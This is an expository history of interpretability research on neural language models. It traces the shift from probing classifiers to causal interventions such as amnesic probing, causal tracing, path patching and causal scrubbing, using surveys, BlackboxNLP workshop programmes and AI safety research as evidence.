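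Someone who edits a network's activations decides which inputs to edit, so the first two are easy to satisfy. Consistency is much harder, because one description can cover several different treatments. The rerun of amnesic probing showed that the effect of removing dependency labels from BERT depends heavily on the removal method. A researcher who reports the effect of removing a property therefore has to say how they removed it and what else the method might have removed.

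#### Choosing what to intervene on

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treated interventions as the organising idea of the field. The survey sorted studies by their mediator, the part of the network whose causal role a study examines. A mediator can be a single neuron, an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a direction that runs across many neurons. Each choice has drawbacks. For instance, finding a direction requires an extra tool outside the network, such as a trained classifier.

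They discussed probing mostly in their history of the field. They wrote that it met a demand for explanations of models like BERT between 2017 and 2019, but that probing studies lacked consistent baselines and often did not verify their claims causally. They suggested that this probably encouraged researchers to look for causal methods. They dated the first signs of the change to 2017 and 2018 and credited the gender-bias study with making causal methods more widely popular in 2020.

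Mueller and colleagues did not dismiss correlational methods. They classed sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from a model's activations without labels, as correlational, like probes. Both can suggest a direction for an intervention to test.

They mainly recommended looking for better mediators and agreeing on standard evaluations, because most studies invented their own. Running more interventions would not remove the need for standard evaluations, since researchers cannot easily compare intervention studies that measure success differently. Mueller and colleagues kept both recommendations in the version of the survey that *Computational Linguistics* published in June 2026, but its subtitle now described the field as "mechanistic interpretability for NLP" instead of "causal interpretability".

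The surveys move from a tentative suggestion in 2018 to a later framework in which the main question is where to intervene. Some of that change comes from their subjects, since a survey of causal methods will naturally give probing less space than a review of probing will. Belinkov's 2021 review leaves out the gender-bias study, which he co-wrote, because the study did not use probing classifiers.

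The surveys are also less independent than they look. Belinkov co-wrote three of the five, and each has at least one author who had already worked on an intervention study: Belinkov and Glass had ablated neurons, Rogers and her co-authors had disabled attention heads in BERT, and Mueller had worked on the mediation study of subject-verb agreement. Their advice is well informed because they knew the weaknesses of probing from experience, but it is better evidence of what researchers who already used interventions thought than of what the average NLP researcher thought.

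### Attention weights and faithful explanations

Researchers were also arguing about whether attention weights are evidence of why a network produces its output, a dispute that had little to do with probes. Many networks use attention, which gives each word a weight and then averages the words' vectors according to those weights. If a network labels a film review positive and gives "brilliant" a weight of 0.7, one might conclude that it chose the label because of that word.

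In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested this idea in two ways. They checked whether attention weights agreed with other measures of a word's importance. They also searched for very different weights that would leave the network's prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. The second test was an intervention, since it changed numbers inside the network and measured the output.

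To see how such weights can exist, suppose "brilliant" and "moving" each have a score of 2, every other word has a score of 0, and the network calls a review positive if the weighted average is above 1. With weights of 0.7 on "brilliant" and 0.2 on "moving", the average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.8. Swapping the two weights doesn't change the average or the prediction, but it would suggest that "moving" mattered most instead of "brilliant".

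Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this test separates the weights from the rest of the model. A trained network computes its attention weights with its own parameters, but Jain and Wallace had treated each weight as freely adjustable. In the example sentence, the network might never give "moving" a weight of 0.7. Researchers later raised much the same objection to ablations and subspace swaps.

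Their other reply, as *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) restates it, was that attention weights only have to provide *an* explanation, and others may exist. That is fair if the claim is that "brilliant" contributed to the prediction. It isn't enough to support the claim that the network would have decided differently without the word, because "moving" alone could still lead it to classify the review as positive.

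Removing the word tests the stronger claim. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith did this in 2019. They removed words in order of supposed importance and recorded how soon the decision changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that weight, gave a better ranking than the weights alone. The 2025 paper on statutes presents a system for predicting which laws apply to a legal case. It cites the reply to Jain and Wallace in defence of attention, but also removes the sentences that received the most attention and checks how the system's predictions change.

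The surveys soon addressed the dispute. Rogers and colleagues warned readers not to treat pictures of attention weights as definitive evidence, and added that the examples shown are often hand-picked. Feder and colleagues wrote that explanations based on attention can mislead, and pointed to causal mediation analysis as another way to study the same parts of a network.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) focused on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. They asked researchers to keep it separate from other criteria for a good explanation, such as plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. If a network classified a film review as positive because it recognised the title and had learned that the film was popular, an explanation that highlighted the word "brilliant" would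 be plausible but unfaithful. Asking people whether they found the explanation convincing would not reveal the mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg grouped existing tests of faithfulness by three underlying assumptions and gave guidelines for running such tests. They argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because probably no explanation could meet that standard, and proposed measuring it by degrees. Interchange accuracy, for instance, is a percentage rather than a yes-or-no result, though it still needs a baseline.

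Their paper was an opinion piece, so its guidelines were only advice to other researchers. Both men also worked on amnesic probing that year, so they, like the researchers who wrote the surveys, were developing interventions themselves.

### The ACL track and public reviews

ACL's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. Joyce Chai and her fellow programme chairs announced it in a blog post, *the first call for papers is out*, which said the track would take papers on how to interpret and analyse models. It was one of four new tracks, alongside ethics, theory and a special theme on the state of the field. In the preface to the proceedings, the organisers reported 3,429 submissions in 25 tracks, more than twice as many submissions as two years earlier. They said they added the interpretability track because understanding how the best models behave was becoming critical as researchers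 pushed their performance further.

ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) give the same reason. None of these descriptions mentions causation, interventions or faithfulness, or favours one method over another, so a probing study would have fitted the track as well as an ablation study. The track probably affected reviewing indirectly, by giving organisers a reason to recruit reviewers who knew the literature and the objections to probing.

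The conference also offered a tutorial, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, by Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020). Belinkov and Gehrmann had just used causal mediation analysis in the gender-bias study.

Track descriptions are written for authors, however, and conferences give reviewers separate instructions. So the lack of a rule in the 2020 announcements doesn't show what ACL told its reviewers that year, or what was in the later guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, which now handles reviewing for ACL conferences.

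Vig and colleagues published *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which has made reviews of the paper public. One reviewer wrote that the paper addressed an important problem, that most interpretability methods can identify what information is present but not whether a model uses it. After reading the authors' response, this reviewer raised the paper's score and recommended a clear acceptance, subject to revisions.

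Vig and colleagues make the same point about the difference between encoding and use in their abstract, in very similar words, so the reviewer may only have been summarising the paper. The comment is good evidence that the reviewer accepted the argument, but weaker evidence that the reviewer would have raised it against a paper that relied on probes.

Another reviewer in the NeurIPS record rechecked the methods and experiments, judged them reasonably sound, and pointed to earlier work that had applied causal techniques to text, including the 2020 paper *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*. In the meta-review, which sums up the case for the final decision, NeurIPS praised the use of mediation analysis as novel and noted that it could be extended to other kinds of bias. If a NeurIPS committee still found the idea novel in 2020, it can hardly have required it routinely.

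A year later, Geiger and colleagues presented causal abstraction at the same conference. They called probing an increasingly important tool, and offered interchange interventions as a way to verify by experiment that a representation has the causal role a researcher assigns to it. Belinkov gave similar advice that year, saying that a claim that a model uses some information needs support from an intervention.

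The surveys, track descriptions and reviews discussed here contain advice that became more definite between 2018 and 2021, and signs that some reviewers welcomed papers that followed it. None contains a rule that interpretability papers must include an intervention. Reviewers may also have begun to reject probing papers that claimed too much, but reviews of an accepted intervention study cannot show this. The evidence would be in reviews of probing papers, especially rejected ones, and most of those reviews remain confidential for ACL conferences.

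## What the workshop's programmes and citation counts show

A change of method should show up in the papers researchers wrote, even if no rule told them to include an intervention. BlackboxNLP's published proceedings are a good place to check because the workshop has accepted many kinds of analysis from the start.

### Six editions

The workshop met every year from 2018 to 2023, according to *BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, its entry in dblp, an index of computer science publications. EMNLP hosted each of these editions except the second, which took place at ACL's annual meeting.

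| Year | Place | Submissions | Full papers | Extended abstracts | Keynote speakers | Best paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Brussels | 76 | 33 | 23 | Yoav Goldberg, Graham Neubig, Leila Wehbe | Giulianelli and colleagues |
| 2019 | Florence | | | | | |
| 2020 | Online | | 31 | 9 | Idan Blank, Roger Levy, Anna Rogers | |
| 2021 | Punta Cana and online | | 43 | 8 | Sara Hooker, Ana Marasović, Willem Zuidema | |
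| 2022 | Abu Dhabi and online | | | | | |
| 2023 | Singapore | 66 | 29 | 17 | Antoine Bosselut, Zhijing Jin | |

The figures come from the front matter that the organisers wrote for four volumes: Linzen and colleagues for the first; Alishahi, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) for *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop*; Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues (2021) for *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop*; and Belinkov, Hao and colleagues (2023) for *BlackboxNLP*. An extended abstract is a short report on work that can still be published elsewhere. In its first call for papers, BlackboxNLP (2018) limited these abstracts to two pages and invited unfinished work as well as work that had already appeared outside NLP.

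The workshop accepted 46 contributions in 2023, down from 56 in 2018. This doesn't mean that interest in the subject fell, because by 2023 researchers could also send good interpretability papers to the track that ACL had created in 2020. Many of the best-known intervention studies were published outside the workshop, including one by Vig and colleagues at NeurIPS. The workshop's proceedings may therefore understate how common interventions had become among its attendees.

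Several of the organisers had done intervention studies themselves. Belinkov and Dieuwke Hupkes, a co-author of the 2018 prize-winning paper, edited the *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2019) with Linzen and Chrupała. Belinkov was also an organiser in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and Giulianelli was one in 2021. These people could have turned the workshop into a venue for interventions if the organisers had wanted to.

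### What the organisers asked for

The introductions to the 2020 and 2021 proceedings repeat much of the 2018 text. None of the three mentions mechanistic interpretability, causation or interventions.

By 2023, the organisers had written a new introduction that listed eight topics. Two were the analysis of representations "via probing and related techniques" and "mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering of neural computations". The other six were explanation methods such as feature attribution, methods from other disciplines, interpretable architectures, open-source tools, opinion pieces, and evaluations with simplified or formal languages.

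The workshop added the new topic and kept probing. Three of the four approaches that Alishahi and colleagues described after the first workshop are still recognisable in the list: decoding information from a network, changing its architecture, and testing it on formal languages. The words "causal" and "intervention" don't appear, although mechanistic interpretability covers some intervention work.

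The 2020 call for papers on the workshop's website included a question about how researchers can assess what a network learns (BlackboxNLP, 2020). The 2023 call kept that question and added another about how to formalise and measure the desirable properties of interpretable models (BlackboxNLP, 2023). The addition shows some concern with evaluation, but it is about what makes a model interpretable, and a researcher could answer it without checking whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in it.

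### Sorting the papers by method

A topic list shows what the organisers would consider, and the papers show what they received and accepted. The organisers didn't sort papers by method, so the classification below is original to this history. It covers the full papers of the first and sixth workshops and relies on their abstracts, in the *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018) and the *Proceedings of the 6th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2023). Each paper goes into the first category that fits:

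1. Intervention on internals: the researchers changed particular activations or components inside a trained model and looked at the effect on its output.
2. Probing: they tested how well some property could be read from a model's vectors.
3. Input attribution: they scored parts of the input by how much each contributed to an output.
4. Behavioural test: they chose inputs and examined only what the model produced.
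5. Other: they did none of these things. This includes new architectures, software, and descriptions of what neurons respond to.

| Category | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on internals | 1 | 5 |
| Probing | 7 | 5 |
| Input attribution | 6 | 1 |
| Behavioural test | 8 | 11 |
| Other | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 29 |

The share of intervention papers rose from 3% to 17%. This is the expected direction, but the numbers are small. Scattering the six intervention papers at random among all 62 would produce a split at least as unlikely as this one about 9% of the time.

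Probing's share barely changed, from 21% in 2018 to 17% in 2023. Input attribution shrank the most, and behavioural testing was the largest category in 2023. So the abstracts provide some evidence that interventions became more common at the workshop, but no evidence that they displaced probing there.

Some papers could have been classified differently. For 2023, the intervention count leaves out *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, in which Juanhe Tan tested whether language models use the reasoning steps they write down before giving an answer. It applies Geiger and colleagues' theory to the text a model has written, not to its activations. Counting it would raise the total to six, but a rule that includes changes to text would also have to include the 2018 study that took punctuation away from parsers. The count also leaves out *Layered Bias*,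 in which Prakash and Lee compared three language models with debiased versions. In the 2018 figures, the least certain case is a paper on ellipsis by Rønning and colleagues. It counts as probing because they examined a network's internal representations for linguistic information, although the abstract doesn't name the technique.

The frequency of "probe" or "probing" in paper titles is an unreliable measure of how common the method was. No full paper from 2018 has either word in its title, although at least eight did some probing, including the seven in that category and the intervention study by Giulianelli and colleagues. Four of the 2023 titles do, but two of those papers are behavioural. Akshat Gupta's *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, for example, tests how well models of different sizes understand words like "few" and "most", without looking inside the models.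 "Probing" had come to mean any careful test of what a model can do.

The 2020 programme, halfway between the two, included both probing and intervention methods. *BERTering RAMS* (Gangal and Hovy, 2020) used attention-based probing to examine what information BERT encodes about the participants in an event. *Controlling the Imprint of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations* (Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues, 2020) studied how these two grammatical changes affect a model's word vectors. Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented interchange interventions at the same workshop.

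### Who got to give a talk

Most accepted papers at BlackboxNLP are presented as posters, and the organisers choose a few for talks. The talks are a better guide than the full list of papers to what the organisers found most interesting.

In 2020, Alishahi, Belinkov and colleagues picked six papers for talks. The talks covered how further training changes BERT's vectors, translation networks with most of their connections removed, the evaluation of attribution methods, how models decide when to stop generating, how models with similar test scores differ, and whether to use attention as an explanation. The paper that introduced interchange interventions appeared as a poster. None of the six talk titles in the 2021 programme suggests an intervention inside a network, and one of the talks is about designing better probing experiments.

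In 2023, four of the eight talks were about intervention studies. The others were about two behavioural studies, a paper on reading the duration of events from BERT's vectors, and a system that writes explanations for product recommendations. A random draw of eight of the 29 papers would include at least four of the five intervention papers only about 1% of the time. The programme is small, and I noticed the pattern only after sorting the papers, so I wouldn't take the 1% too literally. The share of talks still seems to me the strongest sign of a shift that the workshop's records contain, stronger than the number of intervention papers.

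The keynotes changed in a similar way. In 2018, the three invited lectures were about understanding recurrent networks, learning with hidden linguistic structure, and language in brains and artificial networks. In 2020, two of the three still compared models with people, one through human-like language processing and the other through the brain. The third, by Rogers, was about pruning BERT, which is a kind of intervention. Both 2023 keynotes had titles closer to the newer vocabulary. Jin's was "Causal NLP: A Path towards Opening the Black Box of NLP", and Bosselut's was "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning".

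### The intervention papers of 2023

The five intervention papers did quite different things, and only some of them tested whether a model uses a particular piece of information.

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*, by Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, is the paper that most clearly builds on earlier work. They compared three ways of finding the components responsible for gender bias in the small version of GPT-2, which Vig and colleagues had studied: causal mediation analysis; automated circuit discovery, which searches for the parts of a network that matter for a task; and their own method, DiffMask+. The three methods identified many of the same components, though they needed very different amounts of computing.

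Chintam and colleagues then retrained only those components, which reduced the bias and harmed the model's general ability less than retraining the whole model. The reduction in bias makes the list of biased components more convincing. The team also warned that the results depended on the choice of dataset and that bias is hard to define and measure, so the agreement between the three methods may partly reflect their use of the same examples.

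In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues used both observation and intervention to test explanations that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. Suppose GPT-4 explained a neuron as representing years. The observational test checks whether the neuron is active on all the strings that mention a year and on no others. The intervention test checks whether the neuron carries the information that a year is present to the model's output, so that changing the neuron changes what the model does with years.

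Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second. The second result is unsurprising given the first, because a neuron that responds to the wrong things is unlikely to carry the right information. But a neuron could pass the first test and fail the second, just as the toy network's tense coordinate tracked tense perfectly without affecting the pronoun. Huang and colleagues questioned whether single neurons are the right unit to explain.

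*Memory Injections*, by Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, used an intervention to repair a model instead of testing a hypothesis about it. GPT-2 models often fail at questions that require combining two facts, such as naming the capital of the country where a certain tower stands. The researchers added the missing information (here, the name of the country) to the activations at an attention layer. This raised the probability of the right next word by up to 424%, a relative increase that would take a probability of 1% to about 5%. The result shows that later layers can use the information once it is added. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the added information might help wherever the original problem was.

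The remaining two combined interventions with other work. One was *Character-Level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, by Hao Sun and John Hewitt, who had co-written the paper on control tasks. A Backpack language model predicts text from a weighted sum of separate "sense" vectors for each character or word, a design meant to make it easier to interpret. Sun and Hewitt traced one source of gender bias to the senses of particular characters and changed those senses to reduce the bias. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used a probe to find how a network that plays the board game Othello represents the board, then changed the network's play by adding vectors to its activations.

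This last paper used a probe to guide its edits, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done five years earlier. I classified it as an intervention, which hides its dependence on probing. Some of the apparent competition between the two methods comes from giving each paper only one label.

### What the other papers were doing

Many of the other 2023 papers had good reasons not to intervene. In *Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT*, Arnold, Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained BERT on text that had been altered to protect privacy and used probes to test what the model lost. It still encoded properties of individual words, but it was worse at encoding relationships between stretches of text. This claim concerns what the vectors contain, so a probe is an appropriate tool by Belinkov's 2021 standard.

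In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito built a behavioural test of whether models understand negation. They repeated an earlier experiment, found flaws in it, and made a better version from pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb is negated. Of the four models they tested, only the large version of RoBERTa showed the expected trends, and the smaller version of BERT mostly ignored the negation. An intervention could help explain that failure, but researchers first have to establish that it exists.

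Some researchers who still used probes had also taken up the criticism of probing. Zhou and Srikumar, in *METAPROBE*, pointed out that an ordinary probe shows what a classifier can recover from a representation but not how the classifier uses the representation to decide. They instead predicted the classifier's decisions, including its mistakes, from the geometry of the vectors. This was a new way to observe the vectors, but it did not change them. Researchers could accept that probing had a problem without concluding that they needed an intervention to solve it.

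### A shared task scored by interventions

In 2020, the organisers tried a "shared interpretation mission", which led to one paper in the proceedings, on diagNNose, a software library for analysing activations. In 2025, the workshop ran a more ambitious shared task, in which teams competed on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Mueller, Geiger, Belinkov and many colleagues had published the benchmark that year to test whether new methods were better than old ones. It has two tracks and covers four tasks and five models.

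The first track is about finding circuits, the components and connections in a network that matter most for a task. To score a proposed circuit, the benchmark replaces activations outside it with activations from a different input and measures how much of the model's original behaviour remains. The second track is about finding where a model stores a variable, such as one of the digits in a sum. The benchmark swaps the proposed part of the vector between inputs and checks whether the output changes as a causal model predicts, much as in the experiments on causal abstraction.

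On the circuit track, the best methods either estimated the effect of components from gradients or learned which components to keep. On the other track, distributed alignment search did best, and the features found by sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. This comparison needs some care, because distributed alignment search trains on swaps like those in the test, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about the variable.

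Mueller and his coauthors had called for this kind of standard evaluation in their survey a year earlier. A team can use a probe to find a direction, but the score depends on the effect of intervening on that direction. The shared task was voluntary, though, and is evidence about the methods its organisers wanted to compare, not about the workshop's other papers.

### Interpretability papers at the main conferences

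A single workshop may not be representative, but *From Insights to Actions* (2024) covers the conferences that hosted it. In this study, Marius Mosbach and colleagues examined how much interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. They built a citation network of more than 185,000 papers, made up of everything published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023 and the papers that these cited or that cited them. They also surveyed 138 NLP researchers and labelled 556 papers by hand.

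The number of interpretability papers at the two conferences grew almost 80%, from about 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. Over roughly the same period BlackboxNLP stayed about the same size or shrank, which is consistent with researchers sending more of this work to the main conferences. The raw count doesn't show whether interpretability's share of the programme grew, because that also depends on how many papers the conferences accepted in total.

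Other researchers cited the interpretability papers often, and questionnaire respondents generally said that such work mattered to their own. In the hand-labelled papers, many new methods built on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers outside the subfield tended to cite those findings without depending on them. Mosbach and colleagues presumably read so many papers because citation counts don't show whether a paper depends on the work it cites.

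Mosbach and two of his co-authors, Dietrich Klakow and Mor Geva, had presented work at BlackboxNLP in 2023, so they were studying their own subfield. Their sample left out the workshop's papers. More importantly, they measured the influence of interpretability research as a whole and counted probing and intervention studies together, so the growth from 90 papers to 160 could have happened with any mixture of the two.

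## How causal terms and methods travelled to AI safety researchers

Citation counts at NLP conferences miss some of the influence of intervention methods, because many researchers who adopted them published elsewhere. Around 2021, a second group of researchers began to study the insides of language models. Most came from outside NLP, and many thought advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding models would reduce the danger. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the two groups, reports that the newcomers shared most of their research on blogs and forums until mid-2023. They called their work mechanistic interpretability, a term Chris Olah had coined for the Circuits articles. OpenAI researchers published that series, which was about image-recognition networks, between March 2020 and April 2021.

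By the end of 2022, some AI safety researchers were copying activations from one model run into another, as Vig, Geiger and their colleagues had done in 2020. The safety researchers' papers and posts show where some of them got the idea.

### Causal tracing

One route ran through a paper about facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find out where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicts "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

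1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model will probably no longer predict "Seattle".
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise, but set the vector at one word and one layer back to its clean value. The later layers carry on from there.

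They then compare the probability of the right answer across the runs:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

For example, if the three probabilities were 60%, 10% and 40%, the total effect would be 50 percentage points, and the restored vector would account for 30 of them.

Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector, at the last piece of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average. Most of this seemed to come from the feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector separately. Restoring the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward layers at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention layers. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from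 there.

The effects are essentially the ones Vig and colleagues measured in their study of gender bias. They defined an indirect effect by running the old prompt with one component's value from the new prompt. Restoring a clean vector does the same thing, with the corrupted prompt as the old one and the clean prompt as the new one. Meng and colleagues subtracted probabilities where the earlier study had divided odds, so a starting value close to zero can't inflate their results.

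A more important difference is the source of the second run. Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man", so both runs used real sentences. Adding noise is more convenient because nobody has to write a matching sentence for each of the 1,000 facts, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. It also removes everything about the subject at once, so a vector that restores "Seattle" might carry the identity of the Space Needle, leaving later layers to look up its location. Geiger and colleagues had the same problem when a swap that seemed to transfer the relation between two words turned out to transfer the words themselves.

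Meng and colleagues tested their explanation by editing the weights of one middle feed-forward layer, for instance to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that such a layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit.

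Meng and colleagues explicitly acknowledge their debt to NLP, describing causal tracing as causal mediation analysis and crediting Pearl and Vig. Belinkov was an author of both Meng's paper and Vig's. Meng and colleagues don't mention Geiger's interchange interventions when they explain the method.

Meng and colleagues also ran a variant that held the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values during the restoration run, so a restored vector could influence the answer only by other routes. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. They took the idea of measuring effects along particular paths from Pearl. Later that year, another group built a method around this idea.

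### Path patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, studied how the small version of GPT-2 completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the right answer, "Mary", to "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 similar sentences. The researchers wanted to identify the attention heads responsible and work out what each one did.

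Swapping a head's output between two sentences shows its overall effect, but it doesn't show whether the head acts on the answer directly or through other heads. Suppose head A outputs a number, head B doubles it, and the model's answer is the sum of the two. On the original sentence A outputs 1, so B outputs 2 and the answer is 3. On another sentence, A outputs 2. Copying that value into the original run has a different effect depending on where it can go:

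| Where A's new value goes | A's contribution | B's output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original run) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Everywhere | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Only straight to the answer | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only to B | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Path patching measures the last two rows separately. To find out how much A matters through its direct connection to B, the researchers take four steps:

1. They run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names in place of Mary and John, and record all the activations.
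2. They rerun the original with A set to its value from the other sentence, and hold every other head at its original value so that the change can't travel through them.
3. They record the input that B would receive in this run.
4. They run the original once more, change only that input to B, and let everything after it respond normally.

Wang and colleagues say that path patching generalises Vig and colleagues' use of mediation analysis. Path patching splits the effect of a component into direct and indirect parts, whereas Vig and colleagues split the effect of changing a word. It also freezes the heads in between, which is very close to what Meng and colleagues had done with feed-forward layers, although Wang and colleagues cite Meng's paper for other reasons.

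The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the model's output. They first found three heads that copy a name into the output, then four heads that steer those three away from the repeated name, and then the heads that detect the repetition. The final circuit had 26 of the model's 144 heads.

To find out what information the four steering heads passed on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences in which they had changed the repeated name, its position or both. The gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John" was originally 3.55 in Mary's favour. Reversing the position information changed it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing the name as well changed it to −3.16. The heads therefore passed on both the name and its position, but position mattered more.

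Wang and colleagues called this kind of swap activation patching. It is close to an interchange intervention, but they don't credit the method to Geiger. Their introduction cites his 2021 paper on causal abstraction among other attempts to uncover the algorithms inside models.

The study also showed how ablation can mislead. When the researchers disabled all three name-copying heads, the score gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Rogers and colleagues had warned in their survey of BERT that a second head might hold a copy of the same knowledge, but these backup heads copied the name mainly when the usual heads were disabled.

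This complicates the question of what makes a circuit a good explanation. Wang and colleagues defined "faithfulness" as how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's score gap, and their circuit kept 87% of that gap. A simpler circuit came even closer, although it left out the backup heads that the model can fall back on. They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checks that the two still behave alike. Their circuit did well when they removed heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, which is most of the original gap.

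### Causal scrubbing

Wang et al. had to invent their own tests for their circuit. Some of their colleagues wanted a general procedure for scoring any precise hypothesis about a network, and they presented one in Redwood Research's 2022 forum post *Causal Scrubbing*.

A hypothesis in this method is a simple diagram of a computation, together with a list of which part of the network corresponds to each step. Suppose a network takes three numbers and should answer "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C doesn't matter. If this is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless when the input is (5, 6, 7):

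- A's activation can come from any input whose first number also exceeds 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows, choosing the replacement activations at random. It also works backwards through the network, so if A's activation comes from (8, 0, 4), the parts of the network that feed into A can take their activations from other suitable inputs. A single answer can combine activations from dozens of inputs. The hypothesis passes if the network still performs as well as before.

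The Redwood team reported the share of performance that remained, where 100% is the normal network's score and 0% is its score if its answers were unrelated to the questions. They first tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets match. Their hypotheses recovered between 72% and 88% of the network's performance, depending on how much of the mechanism each one specified, and the most detailed hypothesis recovered the least.

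They also tested a popular account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding what followed the current word the last time it appeared. The simple account recovered 35%. When the researchers revised it to let the heads use more information, such as matches of three consecutive words instead of one, it recovered 86%.

#### How it differs from interchange interventions

Both methods turn a hypothesis into predictions about the effects of swapping activations. They allow different swaps, as in the earlier example of a network that computes x + y and then adds z.

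With (1, 2, 3) as the base, the interchange intervention brought in a new value of x + y, so the answer was expected to change. Causal scrubbing would only use an input where x + y is still 3, such as (0, 3, 8), so the answer would be expected to stay at 6.

Causal scrubbing detects a wrong location for x + y by filling the supposedly unimportant parts of the network with activations from random inputs. If x + y really travelled through one of those parts, the network would give wrong answers. Causal scrubbing doesn't test whether a new value of x + y has the predicted effect, but making many swaps at once can reveal problems that single swaps miss. Each of the two methods can therefore accept a hypothesis that the other rejects.

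Like concept removal, causal scrubbing struggles with correlated properties. If two properties always occur together in the data, the permitted swaps are the same for both, so the test can't show which one the network uses. The Redwood team acknowledged this and also pointed out that a hypothesis can score too well if it leaves out parts of the network that work against the right answer, because scrambling those parts may improve the network's performance.

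Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the post and the indirect-object paper, later wrote that the project's main contribution was a negative result. Explanations that had looked convincing, including the one for induction heads, scored poorly, and these results helped persuade the team to stop interpretability research a few months later. He also thought few people had adopted causal scrubbing, partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on several toy models.

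#### What the post credits

The causal scrubbing post cites the indirect-object work as a strong inspiration, which links causal scrubbing indirectly to Vig. It also compares the method with causal tracing and criticises the use of noise, which can put a model in an unnatural state. The post describes causal tracing somewhat loosely, as corrupting every node with noise. Meng and colleagues added noise only to the subject's initial vectors and let the rest of the network respond.

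The post doesn't mention Geiger or causal abstraction. A reader raised this in the comments on Stephen Casper's post *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. One of the first post's authors replied that the team had known Geiger's work well beforehand, thought it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. We therefore can't treat the missing citation as evidence that the team came up with the idea without knowing the earlier work.

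### Automated circuit discovery

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of it. Conmy had worked on the indirect-object paper, and one of his co-authors, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had worked on causal scrubbing.

The algorithm treats the model as a network of connected components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a different input and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is smaller than a threshold, it removes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

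Conmy and colleagues tested their circuit-finding algorithm on a circuit that other researchers had already found by hand. The circuit helps the small GPT-2 complete "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which were in the circuit found by hand. This is encouraging, though the size of a circuit depends on the threshold. Backup components are also a problem. If two connections do the same job, the algorithm may remove the first because the second compensates for its loss, and then keep only the second.

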